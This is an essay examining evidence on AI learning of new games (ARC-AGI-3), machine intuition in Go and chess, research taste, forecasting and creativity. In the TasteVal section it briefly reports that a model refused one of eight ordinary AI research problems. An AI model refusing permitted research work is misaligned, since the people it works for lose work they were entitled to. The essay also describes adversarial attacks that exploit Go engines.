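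A harness can do much more than provide memory. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the credit for the first result belongs to the researchers, whose strategy happened to suit the game. This is why the foundation originally refused to count specially designed harnesses. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts settings that nobody developed for the test and that all customers can use, provided that the company discloses the settings and the cost.

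ARC Prize still has a good reason to publish the lower score. It thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill. People with severe memory loss can get by surprisingly well if they keep good notes. So 62.7% is a fair measure of how well Astra learns when it has to rely on its notes, and 99.9% is a fair measure of how well it learns with its normal memory. Even the lower score is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although that estimate comes from the easier public games.

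### The notes Astra wrote

Astra's notes were unusually compact. It made up a shorthand for each game to record where things were, the rules and its next steps. In a game about lengthening and shortening coloured mechanisms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stands for a colour. In a note from another game, Astra recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

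ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this result shouldn't be compared with theirs. But it is relevant to Vallor's claim that AI tools have no world model to use when they meet a new problem, because a program that predicts where a guard will be next, and corrects itself when it is wrong, is a model of a small and simple world.

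Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, took Astra's notes as support for symbolic methods. In a symbolic system, a fact such as the player's position is a separate item that the system can look up, change and combine with other facts by rule. Astra's shorthand and programs work in much the same way. If a neural network plays best when it writes things down like this, symbols seem to help it do something that it does less well without them.

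The notes are better evidence that symbols are useful than that engineers have to build them in. ARC Prize says Astra generated the shorthand for itself while playing. People who learn algebra also use symbols on paper to do what they can't do in their heads, and nobody has to build the symbols into them first.

A purely symbolic program provides more direct evidence for Marcus's side. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the examples in a grid puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at an impressively low cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined it with the neural system that won in 2025, the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, better than either alone but far below the 2026 winner. Case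 and Danger argue for combining the two approaches rather than relying on symbols alone.

### Practising for the test

The most serious objection is that developers may have produced this skill, too, by training models on many similar puzzles. Puzzles like Chollet's are easy to generate and check automatically, so a company can have a model invent millions of them, solve them and train on the successful solutions. The secret test puzzles would be new, but they would resemble the training puzzles so closely that the model would have little left to learn.

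The foundation thinks this happened with the grid puzzles, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt didn't include the test's name or the colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for them. This is good evidence that the training data included the format, though not that it included the answers.

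ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of practice harder, because only 25 of its games are public and the 110 private ones deliberately use different mechanics. A company could still train a model on thousands of home-made games with the same grid and controls, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Competitors can tune their systems for the test openly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It learned each game by testing guesses with a few moves at a time and saving confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files. It wasn't trained on the test games themselves, so it had to learn their rules as it played. But Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, which people made with this test in mind.

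How damaging this is depends on what the model learned from the practice. If it learned only the solutions to a few hundred types of game, its score is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tasks. But if it picked up a general way of exploring, forming a guess and checking it, as people who play a lot of video games do, then it has learned something about how to learn. Chollet's formula would count the practice as priors and reduce the score in either case, although only the model that had learned just the solutions would be helpless in a new kind of game.

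Games unrelated to ARC can also test whether a model can learn unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is only one success, and the game is a sequel to one that players have written about at length. Still, Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8% at the time, so a low score on the test did not reliably show that a model couldn't cope with a new game.

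*PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether a model that solves a grid puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases. A lucky or partial rule can sometimes produce the right grid. The games test this better, because a player who has misunderstood the rules on the second level is likely to get stuck on the fourth.

### Cost

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Most of that pay was for their time. The electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

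Chollet's definition concerns how much information a learner needs, and he treats computing, energy and time as separate kinds of efficiency that one could add. Astra needed very little experience to learn the games, though it used a great deal of computing. A critic could fairly say that such an expensive system isn't learning efficiently, and the expense matters to anyone who wants to use one, but it isn't a reason to deny that Astra learned the games.

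Costs also vary widely. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on these tests could differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. Frieder's entry played for nine hours on a single graphics card. An objection based on the price of one model in September 2026 may soon be out of date.

### How children explore

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist known for her work on how children learn by exploring, contrasts AI with children in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026). She uses three stories, including one about a golem and one about a digital child. In one well-known series of experiments, small children put blocks on a machine and work out which ones make it light up. Children do this sort of thing all day without anybody telling them to, and they decide for themselves what is worth finding out.

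ARC-AGI-3 tests something narrower. The model is told to win and has to discover what winning involves, but the designers have made sure that a goal exists and that a person can find it within about twenty minutes. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

The scoring also penalizes much of what children do. A child who had found the way out of a level might stay to see what the other buttons did, and every extra press would lower the score. That curiosity could be useful months later in a very different situation, but counting actions within one game can't measure that benefit. The human testers weren't playing like children either, since they earned a bonus for every game they finished.

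So a model can now explore an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as an adult who wants to win it. This result doesn't undermine Gopnik's contrast, which is about exploring when there is nothing to win. The contrast is a strong reason to think that models don't yet learn as children do, but a weak reason to think that they can't learn unfamiliar tasks, since many adults learn a new job mainly for the pay.

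## Intuition: judgement without explicit rules

In ARC-AGI-3, a model can reason for any length of time between moves, but skilled people often act without reasoning at all. A chess master glances at the board and sees a good move, and an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. They often can't explain how they knew.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can pick out a friend's face from thousands but can't explain how we do it. Dreyfus turned this kind of observation against the AI programs of the time, whose authors wrote out everything the program was supposed to know as symbols and rules. He argued that such rules capture only "knowing-that", the facts and procedures a person can state. Most skill is "knowing-how", which people use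 when they drive to work or find the right thing to say. As a lack argument it runs:

1. Expert judgement requires know-how that nobody can state as rules.
2. A program has only the rules that people have stated for it.
3. So no program has expert judgement.

In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought this approach was mistaken because people rely less on rules as they become experts. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed because the instructor said to, while an experienced driver goes by the feel of the car and has forgotten the rule. An expert asked for rules will tend to recite the ones they learned as a beginner.

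Dreyfus's argument against hand-written programs was good, but it didn't reliably predict which tasks they could do. Deep Blue had no know-how in Dreyfus's sense, but it beat Kasparov through sheer speed of search. So a machine can match an expert's results without an expert's intuition, and a win alone doesn't show that it has any.

Premise 2 is false of a network that learns from examples. Nobody has ever written down the rules for recognizing a face, yet networks recognize faces, because training adjusts their weights until they get the examples right. The computer does follow rules when it multiplies the weights, but those are rules of arithmetic, not rules for recognizing faces. They no more show that the network recognizes faces by following rules than the chemistry of neurons shows that people recognize their friends that way. Dreyfus thought that events had proved him right about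 the older approach. "I figure I won and it's over," he said in 2007. The part of his critique that survives is his view that know-how comes from having a body, needs and a place in a culture.

### What intuition is

Herbert Simon, one of the AI pioneers whom Dreyfus attacked, called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In a 1973 experiment, he and William Chase showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master could put most of the pieces back correctly, and a beginner only a few. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. The master's memory was no better in general, but the master had learned familiar patterns over years of play, and each pattern brings to mind the moves that usually go with it.

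On this account, intuition is fast recognition based on experience, without step-by-step reasoning. The definition leaves out what a hunch feels like, so it allows that a machine might have intuition. Psychologists use the same definition to explain human intuition, so it wasn't invented to support the case for machines.

Intuitions can also be wrong. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose snap decisions saved lives. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert must work in surroundings regular enough to provide some reliable cues, and must have had long practice with good feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but picking shares and predicting politics years ahead do not, however confident the experts feel.

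### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go was the natural test of machine intuition. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Strong players often say only that a move looks right. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, far too many for Deep Blue's method, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for judging who is winning.

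AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network proposed moves. It was trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play against other copies, and used the improved version to generate millions of new games. The value network learned from positions in those games to estimate which side would win.

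AlphaGo's search uses both networks to explore continuations. It repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, preferring moves that have turned out well so far or that the policy network rates as likely. When the search reaches a new position, the value network scores the position. A fast, crude player also plays the game out to the end, and AlphaGo averages the score with the result of that game. It then updates its record of every move on the line. After many thousands of lines, it plays the move it has explored most often.

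In outline, the search picks the move with the highest priority:

priority = average result + 5 × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of lines explored from the position so far, and n is the number that began with this move. Results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and an untried move starts at 0. The second term is a bonus that favours likely moves and shrinks as the search explores them.

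Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary move has a P of 0.4, has taken nine-tenths of the lines so far, and has an average result of 0.06. A strange move has a P of 0.0001 and is still untried. After 10,000 lines, the ordinary move has a priority of about 0.08 and the strange one 0.05, so the search doesn't try the strange move. After 40,000 lines, the priorities are about 0.07 and 0.10, so it does. If the value network rates the resulting positions highly, the strange move's average rises and the search keeps returning to it.

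### Who deserves the credit for move 37?

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where convention said that a move so early gave away too much territory. Some commentators took it for a mistake. DeepMind looked up the policy network's figure and found that it had given a human player about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing that move. (Whether the move was creative is a separate question.)

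This figure estimates how likely a person was to play the move, not how good the move was. It shows that AlphaGo wasn't simply imitating human players, and that the network for proposing moves contributed little to the choice. Without the search, AlphaGo would almost certainly have played something else.

But AlphaGo's search could not follow lines of play to the end of the game, as Deep Blue sometimes could when it calculated a forced win, so it depended on estimates of positions far from finished. Those estimates came largely from the value network, which had learned to judge positions from examples. Search found move 37, but the move was chosen mainly because of this learned judgement. A human player who tries an odd idea, reads a few moves ahead and likes the resulting position is doing something similar, and we would normally say that intuition played a part.

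Lee's 78th move in the fourth game supports this division of credit. AlphaGo had also given this move about a one in ten thousand chance, but this time the low estimate hurt it, because its search had spent too little effort on the move. AlphaGo went on to lose the game.

Researchers can also test the network with the search switched off. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned entirely by playing itself, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. (These are Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games for every one it loses.) The network alone was far weaker, but it was still nearly as strong as the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search.

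### Chess without search

Chess is a cleaner test because a network can play it very well without a search program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates from the position and the move alone. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

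A chess model that plays without search reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same share as AlphaZero with search. It can't have solved them from memory, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because programs are better than people at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes. It also had trouble finishing won games, where many moves looked equally good, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move once victory was nearly certain. And the network learned its judgement from a program that searches. This matters less than it may seem, because people also build their intuitions from other people's careful analysis, and the network had to apply what it learned to positions that weren't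 in its training data.

The same study rated two other chess programs with and without search, and search made both much stronger. AlphaZero's value network was rated 1992 alone and 2470 with search, and Leela Chess Zero's was rated 2418 alone and 2858 with search. At those ratings, each program with search would take about 93% or 94% of the points against its own network without it. Learned judgement alone is still enough to beat nearly every human.

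The developers of Leela Chess Zero have since built ChessFormer, which plays better than Ruoss and colleagues' network at a similar size and needs less computing, as Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a probe of a Leela network's internal state could often identify the best move two turns ahead. So a network may look ahead somewhat in a single pass, even without running a search program. This makes it harder to say that such a network only recognizes patterns, and perhaps harder to say the same of a chess master who glances at the board.

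### Choosing which experiment to run

Deciding what research to try next takes more open-ended judgement than playing a board game, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. Researchers often call this judgement taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of it with eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, so programming skill had little effect on the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

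They also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each problem set the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model took 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everybody barely changed the result. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

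That is strong evidence against the claim that machines have no judgement about research. It is weaker evidence of intuition in Simon's sense, because the model could reason for any length of time without using up its computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn found that an earlier model, Opus 5.0, got better results when they had it reason more. They came closer to testing intuition when they asked models to predict an experiment's score before it was run. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply repeating the last score and the maximum that random variation allows, though they could also reason before predicting.

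The problems also suited the models because each experiment received a quick and reliable score, the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein would recognize as helpful. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never tried the problems without the score, so the result doesn't show that people would cope better.

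The experts had better judgement in one respect. The strongest of them ran the same experiment more than once to see how much the results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models struggle to tell which of their results are important.

### Choosing which question to ask

TasteVal gave the models their problems, so it did not test whether they could pick problems worth solving. Scientists tend to prize that part of taste most, and models have done less well at it.

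Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a summary of a published paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which. They usually preferred the 2026 models' designs but found Snyder's questions more valuable. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. If experts can't agree on this, it is unclear what a model would have to learn.

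Anthropic tried to get around the problem with a test that uses only comparisons on which people tend to agree. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on the specific approaches. This test is harsh, since a good idea that nobody happened to pursue counts as a miss. Still, in all three tests, models showed some taste in questions, but less than people who work in the field.

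### Forecasting

Predictions about world events can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. In summer 2026, they led by 0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), which is far too little to distinguish from luck. Professionals still held the top four places in the individual rankings.

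AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, in September 2026. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said they were now close.

The Metaculus results are better evidence of the models' own judgement than results from ForecastBench, another test, because they don't depend on comparison with a market price. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and a forecaster can do well by copying it. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. The Forecasting Research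 Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best AI systems level with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, but parity on the questions that come with a market price is poor evidence of insight.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes harnesses that guide these models through a long process of research, so they don't produce a number at a glance. Skilled human forecasters work similarly, looking up how often similar things have happened and then adjusting. Both eventually have to weigh evidence without a formula for combining it, and the bots now do this about as well as professionals, at least on ordinary questions about the next few months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists what they have yet to show they can do, beginning with conditional questions,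 such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Beaten by a ring of stones

Go programs soon became much stronger than any human, and then people found a way to beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that other programs discovered by playing against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring, and then loosely surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

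People can copy this strategy. One of the researchers, a good player but not a professional, used it without computer help to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, even when each could examine 100,000 positions per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on a popular Go server, and beat it after giving it nine free stones, a head start that a master might give a much weaker player.

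More training has only partly fixed this weakness, although humans find the positions easy to handle. KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

Chase and Simon's master also lost almost all of his advantage when the pieces stood in an unfamiliar arrangement. Intuition is reliable where the expert has had practice, and KataGo, which learned by playing itself, had probably seen very few of these rings. So KataGo could have intuition and still fail in this way. But the failure does suggest that its intuition is shallower than a person's. Someone who had lost a ring of stones this way would soon see what had gone wrong and look out for rings of every shape, which KataGo had not managed after repeated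 training. A system with excellent judgement in ordinary cases may therefore lose it when an opponent is looking for the exceptions.

### Falling objects and hidden balls

Babies are surprised when a ball rolls behind a screen and doesn't come out. This intuitive physics is as good an example of knowledge without stated rules as anything in Go, and it has been harder for machines. Researchers test for it with pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. They use prediction error as a measure of surprise, so a system passes if its predictions are further off for the impossible video.

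In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of ordinary videos, picked out the physically impossible video 98% of the time on one such test, though nobody had taught it any physics. The multimodal language models they tried did little better than guessing. Later that year Meta released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more realistic scenes. Most systems scored around 50%, the same as guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

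Networks can learn some physical intuitions just by watching, but in 2025 those intuitions failed in complicated scenes, which was a serious weakness for robots in particular. Models therefore lacked a person's general feel for the physical world, but one network did so well on a simpler test that it would be wrong to say they had no physical intuition at all.

### A body and something at stake

Dreyfus would not have been impressed by a network trained on videos. He thought that people know what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies and needs, as when a hungry person notices a bakery. He and his brother also held that learners become experts only by getting emotionally involved. For example, a nurse who feels terrible about a bad call learns something from it that a person following a checklist does not.

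AlphaGo is a counterexample to the claim that intuition requires a body and something to lose, since it had neither. Training arguably gave it a substitute for having something to lose. When it lost a practice game, its weights changed to make the losing moves less likely, roughly as regret makes a human player less likely to repeat a mistake. If stakes matter because they help people learn from mistakes, a training score can have the same effect without anyone caring about the result.

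Dreyfus could fairly reply that Go is a special case, because its rules settle what counts as winning and which features of the world matter, and everyday life has no such rules. TasteVal provides some evidence from outside games. Choosing a useful experiment means judging what is relevant among endless possibilities, and a model with no body did this better than the experts. But someone else had still decided the goal and how to score it.

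The best support for his view is that people still chose better questions than models did. Perhaps Snyder's questions were better because he lives in the country whose politics he studies and cares how it is governed. But models may also have had less training in choosing questions, because nobody has a quick way to score them. If so, better feedback would close the gap, even for a model without a body.

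## Creativity in writing and in generating ideas

The claim that machines can't create is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to tell it to do.

Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and he wondered whether people ever do anything really new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2001 objection by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who think this kind of surprise is too easy to produce to show originality. A program may surprise its author because the author made a mistake or a part failed, and nobody would then say that the program had originated anything. The encyclopedia answers that people originate something in almost every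 conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. Chatbots do that too, but most conversation isn't creative, so this standard seems too low.

Lovelace's remark fits a program whose author wrote out every step. It fits a language model poorly, because the developers train the model but don't decide what it will write. People who deny that AI is creative now usually attribute the output to the training data instead of the programmer. They argue that creativity requires more than recombining other people's work, and that models only recombine.

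### What counts as creative

Researchers usually define creativity as novelty plus value. By this definition, a random string of words isn't creative because it has no value, and a photocopy of a great poem isn't creative because it isn't new. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) uses a version of this definition, with usefulness as the value.

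Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as John Donne did when he compared two lovers to the legs of a pair of compasses. Exploring means finding something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a new fugue in the style of Bach. Transforming means changing the rules so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he gave up the system of keys that had organized Western music for centuries.

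If Boden is right that combining familiar ideas can be creative, then "it only recombines" isn't a reason to deny that a model is creative. Donne combined two familiar things when he compared lovers to a pair of compasses. Critics would have to argue instead that models combine ideas badly or never create in any other way.

Models seem reasonably good at combining ideas. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) compared them with people at finding associations, drawing analogies and blending concepts, and every model had a higher mean score than people did. People produced a valid analogy 33% of the time, and the models did so 53% of the time. Wide knowledge probably helped the models, since they tended to link famous people and places, while people used everyday objects and feelings.

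AlphaGo's move 37 is a good test of exploring. Hardly any human player would have chosen it, and it helped win the game, so it was both new and valuable. It also stayed within the rules of Go. The move was creative by the usual definition, and anyone who disagrees needs to add something to it.

Transforming is much harder to test, because the internet text used to train today's models already covers Schoenberg. Researchers could train a model only on poetry written before free verse and see whether it ever abandoned regular metre for a good reason, but most experiments on AI and writing test something easier.

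### Seven unrelated words

Psychologists call the ability to come up with many different ideas divergent thinking. They often test it by asking for unusual uses of a brick or a paper clip, but then judges have to score every answer. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, introduced a quicker test, the Divergent Association Task. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words and turns each into a vector, based on how people use the word across billions of web pages. The score is the average distance between the words:

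score = 100 × average of (1 − cos θ) over all 21 pairs

Here θ is the angle between two words' vectors. The angle is small for words that people use in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog".

One of the published examples is the list bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree. Multiplied by 100, the distance from "bag" to "bee" is 77, from "bag" to "office" 81 and from "bee" to "office" 90. Those three words alone would score (77 + 81 + 90)/3, or about 83. If "shoes" replaces "office", the score falls to (77 + 50 + 86)/3 = 71, because bags and shoes often come up together and the distance between them is only 50. The 21 distances for the whole list total 1,638, so it scores 1,638/21 = 78, which is about average for a person.

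*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 beat the human average and Google's GeminiPro roughly equalled it. Several other models released up to June 2025 also beat the average, but none reached the average of the more creative half of the people, let alone that of the top tenth. A model can fall short of the upper half's average and still outscore most people. GPT-4, with its output set to be more random, averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

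Later studies have mostly found the same. A review by Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, concludes that models beat the average person on divergent thinking in most independent comparisons, but that the best people still do better. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* is less favourable, finding models no better than diverse groups of people on average. Making models bigger may not close the gap with the most creative people. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models and found that scores rose with size, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

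These results are doubtful evidence of creativity. Even in people, the score correlated at only about 0.3 with the originality of the uses they thought of for everyday objects. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the test mainly measures novelty, and uses a program that picks words at random as a baseline. Such a program could score well without creating anything. The models weren't just picking at random, since Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that they scored lower when asked simply for ten words. But they did repeat themselves. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

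### Imitating fifty authors

A literary passage has to be good as well as new, and readers can judge that without knowing who wrote it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same task. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

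In the first condition, the models had only instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
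| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. For example, an odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to ordinary odds of 0.36, which means the AI passage won about 27% of comparisons. The table's percentages for prompted AI come from this calculation.

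The trained writers clearly preferred human work to the prompted models' work. Once the models were fine-tuned, the writers preferred the AI work, narrowly for quality and by a wide margin for style. General readers thought the prompted models wrote better than the human experts, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. But general readers rarely agreed with each other about individual passages, so their average preference combines very different tastes.

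Fine-tuning also removed much of what makes AI prose recognizable, such as its frequent clichés. A leading AI detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Language models can therefore write without the familiar chatbot voice, which seems to come in large part from the way companies train assistants.

Someone who denies that AI is creative can fairly object that the task was imitation. The instructions specified the content and the imitated author supplied the voice, so a model could win without having a voice of its own. But the human experts were imitating too, and they had to choose combinations of images, rhythms and details that the author had never used. In Boden's terms this was exploratory creativity, and expert readers thought the fine-tuned model did it slightly better than the human experts. The experiment can't show whether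 a model could have developed Han Kang's style without her books, or whether a model that writes a good page can sustain a 400-page novel.

### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that AI had been available. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test, gained the most and ended up roughly level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

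But the stories written with AI ideas were more like each other. On the researchers' 100-point similarity scale, access to one three-sentence AI idea made the average story 0.87 points more similar to the rest. This effect was modest, about a tenth of the 8.1-point gap between the least and most typical stories by people working alone.

An invented example shows how AI help can improve each story while making the stories more alike. Four people write stories about a shipwreck, a wedding, a robbery and a lost dog, and readers rate them 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 9. Then a chatbot suggests a plot about a lighthouse keeper with a secret. The first three writers use it, and their ratings rise to 6, 6 and 7. The fourth keeps the lost dog but borrows a better ending, and gets a 7. The average rating has risen from 4.5 to 6.5, but three of the six possible pairs of stories now share a plot, whereas none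 did before.

Someone who reads only one lighthouse story has no reason to rate it lower for resembling the others. Each writer benefits from using the AI's suggestion, but people who read several of the stories get less variety. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, like overfishing.

The loss of variety from using AI seems to depend on who comes up with the idea. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) found that AI-suggested metaphors raised individual ratings but made the collection more uniform. When people thought of the metaphor themselves and AI only helped them explain it, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI.

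Dong and Yakura also simulated the participants. They gave three models a description of each person, including age, education and first language, and had the models write as that person. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75.3% as diverse as the people who wrote without AI. More randomness helped only up to a point. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini's writing became even more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

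### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models also give similar answers. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models from many companies mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers were about a weaver. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced identical mottos for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

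Jiang and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means practically the same text. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this contrast proves little, since any two sensible answers to one question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues describe the lower range as only a guide to the scale. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was still about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

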